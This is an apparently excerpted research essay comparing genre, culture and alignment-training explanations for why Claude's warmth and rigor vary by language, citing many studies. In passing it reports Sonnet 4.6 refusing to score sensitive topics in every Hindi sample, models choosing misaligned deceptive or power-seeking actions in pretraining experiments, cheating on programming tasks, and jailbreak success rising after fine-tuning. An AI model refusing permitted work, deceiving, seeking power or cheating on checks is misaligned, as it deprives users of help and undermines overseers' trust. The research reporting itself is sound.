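Several studies suggest that models learn style less well where they have less text. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) had models continue human texts from many genres. It measured how far the continuations departed from human style, compared with how much two consecutive human passages differ. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* reports that the models did better in English than in Czech, probably because English dominates the training data. Andreas likewise expects author inference to be weaker, or absent, in languages with less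 text.

Bangla has a formal "you", *apni*, and an informal one, *tumi*, and an official letter must use *apni* throughout. *Polite on the Surface, Broken in Practice* (Shuvo, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested five multilingual models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found that mixing the two within one document was a recurring fault. The weakness here is in official writing, so scarcity doesn't always push a model toward a professional style. Further training on 3,356 examples raised a small Llama model's human ratings from 2.2 to 4.7 out of 5. A gap that comes from scarcity may therefore disappear if post-training includes a few thousand suitable examples.

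Some evidence also supports borrowing from English. *Do Large Language Models Have an English "Accent"?* (2024) found that English influenced the vocabulary and grammar of models' French and Chinese. In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) trained small bilingual models and varied how late the second language was introduced. When it was introduced late, the models learned it less well and got less help from the first language, but interference from the first language remained. This experiment tested syntax, with English as the second language, so it is only an analogy for borrowing warmth or rigor from English.

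Style can cross between languages more directly. Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026), in *A Universal Vibe?*, studied words with both a literal and a slang sense, such as "fire", in English, Hebrew and Russian. They split the internal activity of Google's Gemma 2 into about 131,000 features and listed the 100 most associated with slang in each language. In the deeper of the two layers they examined, ten features were on all three lists, compared with an average of 0.74 when they shuffled the labels. Adjusting the shared features changed the formality of the model's output, even in six languages not used to find them. Most of the listed features belonged to only one language, but a model could apply an English style to Hindi through the shared ones.

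Claude leans furthest toward warmth in Hindi and furthest toward rigor in English, so its Hindi style doesn't seem to come from English. The web holds far less Hindi than Russian, so if scarce text made Claude rely on English, its Hindi should resemble English more than its Russian does. Scarcity also depends on the amount of personal text in a language, whereas the mixture formula depends on its share. Hindi could have a larger share of personal writing than Russian but a much smaller amount. The mixture would then make Claude warmer in Hindi, while scarcity would make it less practiced at being warm.

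### Doesn't the chat format settle the genre?

An assistant almost never gets a bare opening. Special markers in its input show where the user's message ends and the reply begins, and it was trained on a great many conversations in this format during post-training. The format therefore almost completely identifies the genre as a conversation with an AI assistant. The mixture formula then implies that the corpus shares should hardly matter.

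An example from Marks and colleagues shows how much chat formatting affects a model's output. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without that formatting, the model continued with the file data of a programming notebook, as if the request had been a line in that file.

The small effect remaining in the last row of the table, a gap of about 1.6 points before rounding, would hardly give two people different impressions of a business plan. Anthropic's sample could still be large enough to detect it, since the gap would be about three times the random error of comparing two languages.

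A scarcity of examples is a better explanation. A model can identify the genre without having learned how to write it in Russian. Conversations with a capable AI assistant were rare in any language before such assistants existed, so the model has to piece together how an assistant writes from related text, such as forum answers, advice columns and manuals, and from whatever examples post-training supplies. If the related Russian text is mostly manuals, and most of the post-training examples are in English, the Russian assistant may sound like a manual.

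This answer is the strongest reply to the objection, but it makes the genre hypothesis depend on how much post-training Claude received in Russian. If that training included plenty of good Russian examples, the manuals would have little effect. The reply therefore partly relies on a rival explanation, uneven alignment training.

### What the view predicts

| Prediction | What would count against it |
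| --- | --- |
| English and Russian training text has a larger professional share than Hindi and Arabic | Equal shares, or the opposite order |
| Base models already lean toward warmth or rigor in the same languages as the assistant | No difference between languages before post-training |
| More professional text in one language makes replies in it more rigorous | Replies become more formal but correct and question no more than before |
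| Training on the same genres in the same amounts in every language shrinks the gap | The gap stays the same |
| The gap is widest for short, vague requests | An equal gap when the request makes the genre obvious |

The fourth prediction is the most direct test, because genre mix would not be the cause if the gap stayed the same after developers equalized the genres. The last prediction tests only the mixture formula, because scarcity can produce a gap that no prompt removes. If a fading gap counts as evidence for the mixture and a lasting gap counts as evidence for scarcity, neither result can refute the hypothesis. It would help to first measure how much personal text each language has and predict which pattern should appear.

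Genre mix probably doesn't explain some of the differences between languages. In the LessWrong test *Do frontier LLMs still express different values in different languages?*, Sonnet 4.6 refused to score sensitive topics in all 20 Hindi samples, and no other combination of model and language behaved that way. A different genre mix should shift a model's manner gradually, so a blanket refusal looks more like an effect of safety training.

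Arabic is harder for the hypothesis to explain. It is one of Claude's two warmest languages, but BLOOM's Arabic was overwhelmingly formal, and if Claude learned from similar text, one might expect rigor instead. A defender could reply that Claude's Arabic corpus is different, or that formal Arabic includes sermons, novels and news, which are not what Anthropic meant by professional writing. The second reply is reasonable, since formal text can also be very courteous and Anthropic counts polite language as part of Claude's warmth in Arabic. But it also means that evidence about formality can't replace a count of professional texts.

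## The case for culture as the cause

According to the cultural explanation, a model adopts a community's norms when someone writes to it in that community's language. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, call a version of this "the intuitive hypothesis" before testing it. Claude's warmth in Arabic would be less puzzling if all kinds of Arabic writing were courteous. A sermon, a business letter and a forum post could all treat the reader generously, however formal they were, and a model would learn to do the same from any mixture of them.

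In the mixture formula, culture changes the share of warm wording within each genre. Take two languages whose training text is half professional and half personal. In language A, 20% of professional continuations and 70% of personal ones are warm. In language B, the figures are 40% and 90%. With no context, the warm share is 45% in A and 65% in B. If $w_g$ is the warm share within genre $g$, the gap after a prompt $x$ is

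$$\sum_g p(g \mid x)\,(w_g^B - w_g^A).$$

In this example, the languages differ by the same amount in every genre, so the gap is 20 points for any prompt. When only the genre mix differed, a prompt that made the genre clear enough cut the gap from 20 points to 2. Real cultural differences would vary more by genre, since a tax manual leaves less room for courtesy than a letter does, but they shouldn't disappear once the genre is obvious. This favors culture as an explanation for an assistant's behavior, because the chat format makes the genre obvious in almost every conversation.

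Andreas's account of author inference suggests how culture could shape a model's style and values. Most people who write in Hindi grew up among Hindi speakers, so the language of a text is evidence about its author's habits. A model that infers who is writing would therefore predict that a Hindi-speaking mentor gives advice the way Hindi-speaking mentors do, without being told to.

Bilingual people may similarly shift toward the norms of a culture when they use its language, a hypothesis described in *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*. In one example, Chinese-English bilinguals had more positive attitudes toward mental health issues when they read a scenario in English than in Chinese. Survey researchers know a related "language-of-interview effect", and *Implicit bias in digital health* suggests that the language of a prompt may likewise activate different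 parts of a model's training data.

Colleagues might well call a bilingual manager tactful for softening criticism in one language and stating it directly in another. On the cultural view, some of the difference between Claude's Hindi and Russian replies could reflect the same kind of tact.

### Answers that change with the language

The best-known supporting experiment, reported in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (Lu, Song and Zhang, 2025), compares English with Chinese. The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT and then ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, on two constructs from cultural psychology. Social orientation is whether people put their own goals first (independent) or the group's (interdependent). Cognitive style is whether people rely on formal logic and explain behavior by personality (analytic) or attend more to context and explain behavior by the situation (holistic).

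MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds* describes tasks in which the models rated statements such as "I respect decisions made by my group" and chose between pairs of circles with different amounts of overlap, which represented how close a person is to family or colleagues. The models also judged whether personality or circumstances had caused someone's behavior, solved logic puzzles and estimated how likely things were to change. According to MIT Sloan's *Generative AI’s hidden cultural tendencies* (2025), each model gave 100 replies per measure in each language.

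Both models gave more interdependent and more holistic answers in Chinese than in English. The difference also affected practical advice. When asked to choose an insurance slogan, GPT tended to choose "Your family's future, your promise" in Chinese and "Your future, your peace of mind" in English. When the researchers asked GPT in English to answer as a Chinese person, its answers moved toward the Chinese pattern. This is consistent with author inference, because a stated role and a language could both be cues to the same kind of author.

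Asking a model one question a hundred times measures its answer to that question quite precisely, but a different question might have given a different result. Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, criticize the original study for using only two models and 4 to 12 items per task. They tested eight models, including newer versions of GPT and ERNIE, in four experiments with 30 to 60 items each. They had to write their own items because Lu and colleagues had not released theirs. None of the four experiments showed an overall effect of language. GPT was sensitive to language in two experiments and ERNIE in one, but no model was sensitive to it in the logic experiment.

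This replication may have missed an effect of language. In the experiment on explaining behavior, the prompts told models to answer as an "average Chinese person", a role that Lu and colleagues found pushes English answers toward the Chinese pattern. Averaging eight models could also hide a real effect in one or two. Still, a tendency that appears in some tasks but not others is hard to attribute to norms that pervade a whole language.

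Even if the original result holds, it doesn't favor culture over genre. Official announcements often mention groups and duties, so a model whose Chinese training text contained more such announcements might sound more interdependent for that reason alone. Lu and colleagues compared the models' answers but did not vary the training text.

Osmonbekov (2026), in Fortune, describes a study in Nature that gives more direct evidence about training text. The study found that Chinese state-controlled media enters AI training data and can influence how models answer questions about China. GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favorable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. The content of Chinese texts plausibly affects the answers in Chinese, but in this case the content is the government's position, which may differ from what Chinese speakers think.

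In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) ran the experiment closest to the business plan. They wrote 20 requests for advice based on real questions to chatbots, on subjects such as health, business and education, and left out anything that pointed to a culture. They translated the requests from English into Hindi, Chinese, Swahili, Hebrew and Brazilian Portuguese. Five models answered each request ten times in each of the six languages, giving 6,000 replies.

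Jain and Chopra then translated the replies into English and had another language model assign each one to Western, Indian, Chinese, African, Latin American or Jewish culture. It matched most replies to the culture associated with their original language. The clues to culture survived translation, so they must have been partly in the content.

But the clues may not have been norms. A reply about saving money that mentioned rupees and the cost of a family wedding would look Indian in any language, whether it was gentle or severe about the person's spending. Such details may be good adaptation, since someone who writes in Hindi probably lives in India. They don't show that the reply expresses different values, and Jain and Chopra did not measure warmth or rigor.

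They measured quality, and the judge consistently scored replies in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew lower than those in the other three languages. To check for bias against Hindi, they translated some English replies into Hindi and some Hindi replies into English. The replies originally in English still scored better. This difference is more consistent with uneven training than with culture, because no community has norms that favor worse advice. However, a judge could mistake an unfamiliar way of advising for a poor one.

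### Do the differences match those between people?

If Claude's Hindi and Russian replies reflect the norms of Hindi and Russian speakers, they should differ roughly as those speakers do. The genre hypothesis doesn't imply this, since a large share of manuals in the pretraining text would affect a model's replies whatever the language's speakers believed. Comparing models with people can therefore test the two views.

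Finding that answers vary with language does not by itself show that culture is the cause. Aksoy (2024), in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, found that models' moral profiles changed with the language and interpreted this as the models adapting to each language rather than imposing English norms. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, point out that those models rated purity (avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination) as more important in Western languages than in Eastern ones, even though other research associates a Western outlook with low purity ratings.

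*LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) contains the most thorough comparison. The researchers put 63 survey questions to ten models in eleven languages and paired each language with one country, such as Hindi with India. The questions came from the World Values Survey, which interviews people around the world, and from a survey by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede that combines answers into six dimensions, such as individualism. Native speakers corrected the translations. In some prompts, the researchers asked the model to answer as a human, without naming a culture, and in others as a person from the paired country.

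For each question or dimension, the researchers correlated the models' scores with people's scores across countries. A correlation of 1 would mean that the models' answers rise and fall from country to country exactly as people's do, and 0 would mean no relation. The averages were:

| Prompt | Hofstede's dimensions | World Values Survey questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Local language, no culture named | 0.10 | 0.23 |
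| Local language, culture named | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| English, culture named | 0.53 | 0.44 |

Changing the language moved the answers about as much as naming a culture did, but mostly in directions unrelated to the differences between people. The bottom row shows that the models had some knowledge of those differences, since they could use it in English. This is awkward for the culture view, because writing in Arabic or Hindi doesn't reliably bring out what the models have learned about the norms of Egypt or India. Answers to the English prompts may also reflect what outsiders have written about a country, including stereotypes.

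Some correlations were well above the averages. With no culture named, the correlation was 0.55 for the importance of religion and 0.62 for whether casual sex is justifiable. On individualism, it was 0.79 for GPT-4o and 0.74 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but −0.31 for Mistral's model. Individualism is close to what Lu and colleagues call an independent orientation, so their result may hold for GPT without extending to other models or values. With only eleven countries, however, any single correlation is quite uncertain.

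All ten models also had similar default values, closest to those of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. On some questions that divide people sharply, the language of the prompt hardly changed the models' answers. For abortion, for example, the standard deviation of the country averages was 45% of their mean among people, but only 7% among the models when the prompt named no culture.

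Vicario and colleagues found a similar pull toward Western values across many more countries. They asked GPT-4o-mini to rate how justifiable 13 actions are, from tax cheating to euthanasia, in the languages that two large surveys had used in each country. The answers varied considerably by language, but they matched public opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries. The differences between Western countries and the rest were smaller in the model's answers than in the surveys.

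This compression came mainly from questions about homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, on which the model stayed near the relatively accepting Western average in every language. One passage of the paper contradicts this, describing the model as more restrictive than local opinion outside the West on these questions. On political violence, the model's answers varied more between countries than people's did. A model that had simply absorbed each population's opinions would probably show neither pattern.

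Haslett and colleagues found that prompting models in Chinese made their answers slightly more like those of Chinese participants, as the culture view predicts. They gave two surveys to ten Chinese and ten American models and measured how similar each model's answers were to those of individual Chinese and American participants, on a scale from −1 to 1. All 20 models were closer to the Americans. On questions from the World Values Survey, the gap was about 0.30, while prompting in the participants' own language raised similarity by only about 0.04.

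Newer models show the same mixture. *Do frontier LLMs still express different values in different languages?* found that Arabic prompts generally lowered scores for homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion and raised those for religion, as one might expect. But it also found relatively high scores for homosexuality in Chinese from GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, although Chinese people in the survey data that Haslett and colleagues used found it less justifiable than Americans did. The Argument found almost no adaptation on gender roles. The models strongly disagreed in each of six languages that a son's education should come before a daughter's.

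### Moral dilemmas in six languages

People rarely ask an assistant survey questions, but a moral dilemma is a little closer to a request for advice. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave dilemmas to 13 open models in English, Spanish, Chinese, Russian, Arabic and Hindi. One of their four collections of dilemmas included judgments people had made in each of the six languages, so the researchers could compare, for example, the models' Hindi answers with Hindi speakers' own views without relying on translation.

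They scored agreement with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's positive answers that are correct with the share of all correct positives that it finds. The average scores were 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. If models adopted the norms of whichever language they were using, their answers in Hindi should have matched those of Hindi speakers about as well as their answers in English matched those of English speakers.

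The Hindi score is so low that a difference in values is unlikely to explain it. On a two-way choice with evenly split answers, random guessing would score about 0.5, and giving the same answer every time would score 0.33. The models may have misunderstood the Hindi dilemmas or favored one answer regardless of the content. In either case, the score mainly reflects poor performance in Hindi, which would make any cultural influence hard to detect.

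A collection of Chinese dilemmas is more informative because the scores were closer together. Chinese annotators supplied the judgments, and Farid and colleagues translated the dilemmas into the other five languages. Scores were highest in Russian, at 0.51, and slightly higher in English than in Chinese. The models were therefore no better at matching the annotators' judgments in the annotators' own language.

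To look for the values behind the models' choices, Farid and colleagues also tested whether people's answers to a questionnaire on moral foundations, such as care, loyalty and authority, predicted those choices. Care did not predict them in any of the six languages, and no foundation did in Arabic, Chinese or Hindi. The few significant links were inconsistent, and the link with fairness ran in opposite directions in English and Spanish.

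One result does resemble a cultural difference. Farid and colleagues had a second model classify the explanations that Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B gave for its judgments. In five languages, the leading framework was utilitarianism (judging actions by their outcomes). In Hindi it was deontology (judging actions by duties and rules), which they note fits earlier work on the importance of duty in South Asia. But the result comes from one model, and the classifier's scores were further from an expert's in Hindi than in English.

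Poor translation and the order of the answer options can also create false differences between languages. To address both problems, Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026), in *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, used only human translations in eight European languages and systematically varied the order and labels of the options. They tested more than thirty models. On some questions, answers agreed completely within and between models, while on others they differed. Every consistent model that had been through instruction tuning, an early part of post-training, showed language-specific behavior, but only on certain questions.

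Culture could produce such a pattern, since communities agree on many things and a model should then give the same answers in their languages. But preference fine-tuning, the part of post-training that uses comparisons between answers, could also produce it by making a model's answers uniform on some subjects but not others. Labat and colleagues call for more work on this selective effect.

### Surveys and corpora record different people

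A model's values can differ from survey results and still reflect the local culture, because a model learns from text and a survey measures a population. Suppose 70% of a language's speakers disapprove of divorce and have each written one web page about it, while the other 30% have each written five. For every 100 speakers, 70 pages express disapproval and 150 do not, so only about 32% of the pages express the majority view. A model that learned this corpus perfectly would look much more liberal than the population, even though local people wrote all of the text.

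Speakers of the same language may also belong to different communities. Vicario and colleagues compare a model's Spanish answers with public opinion in Argentina, Chile and Mexico, among other countries. If public opinion differs between these countries, a model that goes by language alone can't match all of them. It also can't distinguish someone writing in English in Texas from someone writing in English in Nairobi.

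So the evidence should lower confidence in the culture view without eliminating it. Suppose a good match with surveys is 60% likely if culture is the main cause of the differences and 20% likely if it is not. A poor match is then 40% likely in the first case and 80% likely in the second, so finding one would halve the odds that culture is the main cause. These numbers are invented, but a defender of the culture view who expected a good match before seeing the studies should become somewhat less confident.

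Distinguishing speakers from writers also narrows the claim. The model would then be taking up the norms of the people whose Hindi pages entered the corpus, rather than those of Hindi speakers in general. Who those people are depends partly on which genres the corpus contains, and a society helps determine which genres its members write. This makes the cultural explanation hard to distinguish from the genre hypothesis.

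### Norms of conversation

A better reply from defenders is that these surveys measure the wrong thing. The World Values Survey has a question on whether divorce is justifiable, but none on how to tell an acquaintance that a sales forecast is unrealistic. Two communities could agree about divorce, taxes and religion and still have very different customs for giving criticism. The survey comparisons did not measure politeness or praise, which made up much of Claude's warmth in Hindi and Arabic.

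*Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models* (Baluta, 2026) likewise lists "pragmatic calibration" separately from "cultural framing" among the things that may vary when a model receives the same request in different languages. Pragmatics is the study of how people use and understand language in context, including how directly they make requests or complaints.

Following local conventions need not change what the reader learns. Imagine two communities with different conventions for praise:

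| What the reviewer thinks of the plan | Where praise is sparing | Where praise is generous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It is weak | "This has serious problems." | "This is a start." |
| It is fair | "This is acceptable." | "Very good work." |
| It is good | "Good." | "Brilliant." |

Someone used to generous praise knows that "very good work" means the plan is fair. If Claude followed each community's convention, a labeler would find more encouragement in the feedback for that reader than in the feedback for a reader used to sparing praise, but both readers would reach the same conclusion about their plans. Using the sparing phrases everywhere would be a mistake, because a reader who expects "brilliant" might take "good" as a polite rejection.

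This defense can justify how a judgment is worded, but not leaving the judgment out. If the Hindi reply never mentioned that the sales forecast rested on thin evidence, the reader could hardly infer that problem from the strength of the praise. A convention of hinting at faults might help, but only if Claude gave the hint. To decide whether Claude's warmth in Hindi is appropriate, we would need to ask Hindi-speaking readers what they had learned about their plans from its replies.

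The conversational version of the culture view is the most plausible but also the least tested. None of these studies measured how Hindi and Russian speakers give feedback, so they can't show whether Claude's replies resemble local practice. Testing that would require people from each community to answer the same requests as Claude.

Without such data, it is too easy to find a cultural explanation after the fact. For instance, Claude's lean toward candor in Dutch consisted of admitting its own errors. This seems to fit Dutch speakers' reputation for directness, but that reputation is mostly for criticizing other people's work.

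## The case for alignment training as the cause

Language models tend to do worse in Hindi than in English. They give worse advice, and their moral judgments match those of Hindi speakers poorly. Claude's warmth in Hindi could be another sign that its training worked less well there. In the strongest version of this view, post-training largely sets the values an assistant expresses, and it works less well in languages with less data. If both claims are true, the apparent effect of genre is really a gap in alignment, and Claude would be close to its intended character in some languages and further from it in others.

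Anthropic had some reason to expect such gaps. Its system cards, the technical reports that accompany each model release, had already recorded differences between languages in what Claude knows and how it handles sensitive requests.

### How post-training sets values

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning on example answers, followed by preference training on comparisons between answers. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked how each stage affected the opinions of four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. These had 3 to 8 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The researchers asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, at many points during training, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

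The researchers compared two popular fine-tuning datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between people and a chatbot, while Alpaca contains tasks and answers that a language model generated. Training on WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, and the share came close to its peak within the first 9% of training steps. Training on Alpaca raised neutral answers by only 1 point and supportive answers by 15. These changes matched the most common stance in each dataset, as 72% of the WildChat examples related to the test topics were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive. Developers mainly use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, so they could easily give a model opinions, or a warm manner, without meaning to.

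Preference training on standard datasets then changed the models' opinions very little. In those datasets, the better and worse answers usually took the same position and differed in length, tone or style. Warmth is closer to tone than to an opinion on immigration, so preference training that barely changes opinions could still make a model like Claude warmer.

Bhatia and colleagues also created 9,453 pairs of answers that took opposite positions. One common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), strengthened positions that fine-tuning had already favored but only partly reversed the others. Another, proximal policy optimization (PPO), changed little in either direction. PPO trains a model to earn a high reward but penalizes it for moving away from the fine-tuned version. The ideal result of that trade-off is

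$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the fine-tuned model, $r$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Training therefore multiplies the odds of a warm reply by a factor that depends only on the rewards and the penalty.

Suppose a fine-tuned model replies warmly 75% of the time in Hindi and 25% in Russian, which is odds of 3 to 1 and 1 to 3. If preference training then rewards rigor enough to divide both odds by 9, warm replies fall to 25% in Hindi and about 4% in Russian, but the odds of warmth are still nine times as high in Hindi. Preference training of this kind preserves this difference in odds between languages, whatever caused it, although a strong enough reward would make warm replies rare in both.

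Fine-tuning can also exaggerate an imbalance in its data. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) post-trained three base models on survey questions that pairs of groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, tend to answer differently. They varied each group's share of the example answers from 0 to 100%. When the models answered directly, their answers matched the majority group's even more often than the examples did. When the models reasoned first, this exaggeration mostly disappeared, but their answers still followed the balance of the data. So if 60% of the Hindi examples in a fine-tuning dataset were encouraging, the assistant might be encouraging in well over 60% of its Hindi replies.

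A second round of fine-tuning on balanced data removed the preference from every model Liu and colleagues tried, including those that had almost always sided with one group. DPO on balanced data changed the models little. A developer who wanted to correct Claude's manner in one language would probably do better to fine-tune it on new example answers than to run DPO on more comparisons.

Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* found that fine-tuning matters similarly in much larger models. The researchers gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning. The resulting models were very similar to the released ones on tests of misalignment, unnecessary refusals and cheating on programming tasks. The researchers attribute this behavior to pretraining and fine-tuning together, and caution that other model families may differ.

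### Whether pretraining survives

Bhatia and colleagues never varied the pretraining text, so they can't show that it makes no difference to the finished assistant. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did vary it in *Alignment Pretraining*, the experiment that Marks and colleagues cite. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter English models on 550 billion tokens each, changing only the text about AI. For two of the models, about 1% of the corpus consisted of synthetic documents in which AI systems behaved either well or badly. The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios with a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action.

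On the scenarios that the synthetic documents covered, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Extra documents about AI behaving badly raised this to 51%, and extra documents about AI behaving well lowered it to 9%. All the models then went through the same post-training on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. Afterward, when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose misaligned actions 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on the documents about AI behaving well.

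Pretraining can therefore affect an assistant's values even after substantial post-training, as the genre hypothesis requires. However, this pretraining taught values unusually directly, with about 2,800 documents for each covered scenario that described an AI facing a similar choice and explained why it acted as it did. Safety examples also made up only about 7% of the post-training conversations and 10% of the preference pairs. They dealt mostly with misuse and toxicity, while the scenarios tested deception and power-seeking. Post-training may therefore have had little effect on those behaviors.

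The model whose pretraining included text about badly behaved AI behaved worst of the four before post-training but better than the ordinary model afterward. Tice and colleagues suggest that exposure to such text may make bad behavior easier for post-training to target. If something similar can happen with style, a corpus full of manuals might not produce an assistant that sounds like a manual, even if the corpus does affect the assistant's style.

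The order of the text also seems to matter. Adding the documents about good behavior only in the last 1% of base-model training used about a tenth of the synthetic text and, after post-training, worked almost as well as adding them throughout. Developers often save higher-quality text for the end of pretraining. The genres in that final portion could matter more than the average mix, which the genre hypothesis usually refers to.

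Other work suggests that what a model learns in pretraining can persist through later training. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites two studies in which behavior learned in pretraining was harder to remove than behavior learned in post-training. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), models that had learned their intended values from the start of pretraining kept their advantage on tests of values after post-training and further training on 60,000 chemistry samples. Their resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) did not last as well, so broad values may persist longer than learned refusals. The success rate of direct attacks rose from about 2% to between 20 and 60% across all the models, though mixing 3,000 safety examples into the chemistry data restored the original rate.

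Whether a model keeps the values it learned in pretraining seems to depend on what the later training is about. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with a Llama model that had received extra pretraining on 3,000 synthetic texts about compassion for animals. They fine-tuned one copy on 5,000 examples of general helpful answers and another on 5,000 programming examples. On English questions about animals, the original model scored 60%. The programming copy kept the earlier values and scored 65%, but the helpfulness copy lost many of them and scored 36%.

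This finding helps reconcile the results of Bhatia and colleagues with those of Tice and colleagues. Fine-tuning on conversations about immigration can override whatever stance on immigration a base model had learned, while safety data about toxic language may leave a tendency toward deception in place. Because giving advice and feedback is a central part of what an assistant learns in post-training, post-training should override most of the genre mix's effect on feedback about a business plan in English. In Hindi or Russian, that depends on how much of the post-training reaches those languages.

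### Post-training in languages other than English

Developers can post-train a model for Hindi in several ways, and each can leave it different from the English version.

Translating English examples is cheap, but a translated answer keeps the structure and politeness conventions of the original. An English reviewer's "I'd take another look at these numbers" is a fairly serious warning, but a literal translation could read as an optional suggestion. Native speakers can write better examples, though they cost more and are harder to recruit in large numbers. They also bring their own ideas of good feedback, so cultural norms can enter a model through post-training as well as pretraining text.

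Preference training often relies on a reward model, a program that learns to score answers from people's comparisons. If most of those comparisons were in English, the reward model may be less sensitive to the difference between a careful Hindi answer and a merely pleasant one. In the formula for PPO, this is enough to create a gap between the languages, without any influence from genre or culture. Suppose the fine-tuned model is warm 75% of the time in both languages, and the rigorous answer gets $2.2\beta$ more reward than the warm one in English but only $1.1\beta$ more in Hindi. Training then divides the odds of warmth by about 9 in English and 3 in Hindi, so the warm share falls to 25% in English but only to 50% in Hindi.

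Developers can also rely on transfer, the tendency of training in one language to change a model's behavior in others. Seawell and colleagues used only English post-training data. On animal questions, the programming model beat the helpful one by 32 percentage points in English and by 26 in other languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Thai, so about four fifths of the effect carried over. If alignment training usually transferred this well, a large gap between languages would be unlikely.

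On a broader test of moral reasoning, the programming model led by 25 points in English, but the two models were about equal over English, Malay and Hindi questions combined. Seawell and colleagues found a reason in the Hindi answers. The programming model replied in Hindi 60% of the time and the helpful model only 23%, and Hindi answers from both scored 0.22 to 0.27 lower than English ones on a scale from 0 to 1. The helpful model avoided much of this penalty by replying in English. The models may also have answered some of the animal questions in English, in which case the transfer figure is too high.

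This is evidence of weaker performance in Hindi, but it concerns quality rather than warmth and comes from a small model with much less post-training than Claude. In the LessWrong test, Sonnet 4.6 refused to score any sensitive topics in Hindi, which is a more direct sign of uneven alignment in Claude.

A gap could be hard to find by reading the training examples. Developers often have one model generate examples for another, and Liu and colleagues found that this passed on the first model's preferences even when none of the examples asked for an opinion. According to Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, removing examples that show an unwanted trait often fails to remove the trait from the model. A set of Hindi examples could make an assistant too warm even if each one looked reasonable.

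### A constitution and its instructions

Anthropic bases part of Claude's alignment training on a constitution, written principles that the model uses to judge and revise its own answers. *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) compares Claude Sonnet 4 with people in 90 countries on 55 World Values Survey questions, chosen because countries disagree strongly on them. Claude's answers correlated most closely with those of Germany (0.86), the Netherlands (0.85) and New Zealand (0.84), and least with those of Libya (0.28). On most questions, its position was more extreme than any country's average.

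Pourdavood also turned the questions into requests for advice. For example, the question of whether homosexuality is justifiable became a message from a parent whose son had just come out as gay. Some prompts began "I'm writing to you from" and named one of 12 countries, including India and Egypt. Naming a country changed the framing of Claude's advice somewhat but had no measurable effect on the values behind it.

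These prompts were in English, so they don't show how Claude behaves in other languages. In the LessWrong test, however, writing in Arabic generally lowered the scores that newer Claude models and GPT-5.4 gave to homosexuality and abortion. If Claude were adapting to local norms, telling it that the user was in Egypt should have had some effect too. One possible explanation is that alignment training holds Claude's values in place more firmly in English than in Arabic. The two tests used different models and different kinds of prompt, so the comparison is only suggestive.

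Pourdavood's results also can't show how much of Claude's profile comes from the constitution. Its writers share much the same cultural tradition as the people who wrote most of the training text, so either the constitution or the training text could have produced answers close to Germany's. The change in framing is another reason for caution, because much of Claude's warmth comes from how it frames its answers. A model could take the same position on a parent's dilemma in every language and still be gentler in some of them.

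Written principles might also work differently in different languages. Mason (2026), in *Imperative Interference*, took the instructions that Anthropic gives its programming assistant, Claude Code, and had Google's Gemini translate them into Mandarin, French and Spanish. The users' messages stayed in English. Mason scored how well four models followed the instructions, where 1 is perfect:

| Model | English | Mandarin | French | Spanish |
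| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Three of the models did best in English, as the alignment view would predict. But the model from Mistral, a French company, did worst in English, and Haiku did worst in Spanish, which has far more web text than most languages. The amount of data therefore predicts these scores poorly.

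Mason's explanation is social register, meaning the kind of authority a sentence carries. This is narrower than the sense of "register" that corresponds to genre. A command such as "never do X" may be more binding in some languages than in others, while a statement such as "X: disabled" should transfer more easily. Rewriting one instruction as a list of statements reduced its variation across languages by 81%. Haiku had completely ignored the original Mandarin version but followed the rewritten one every time.

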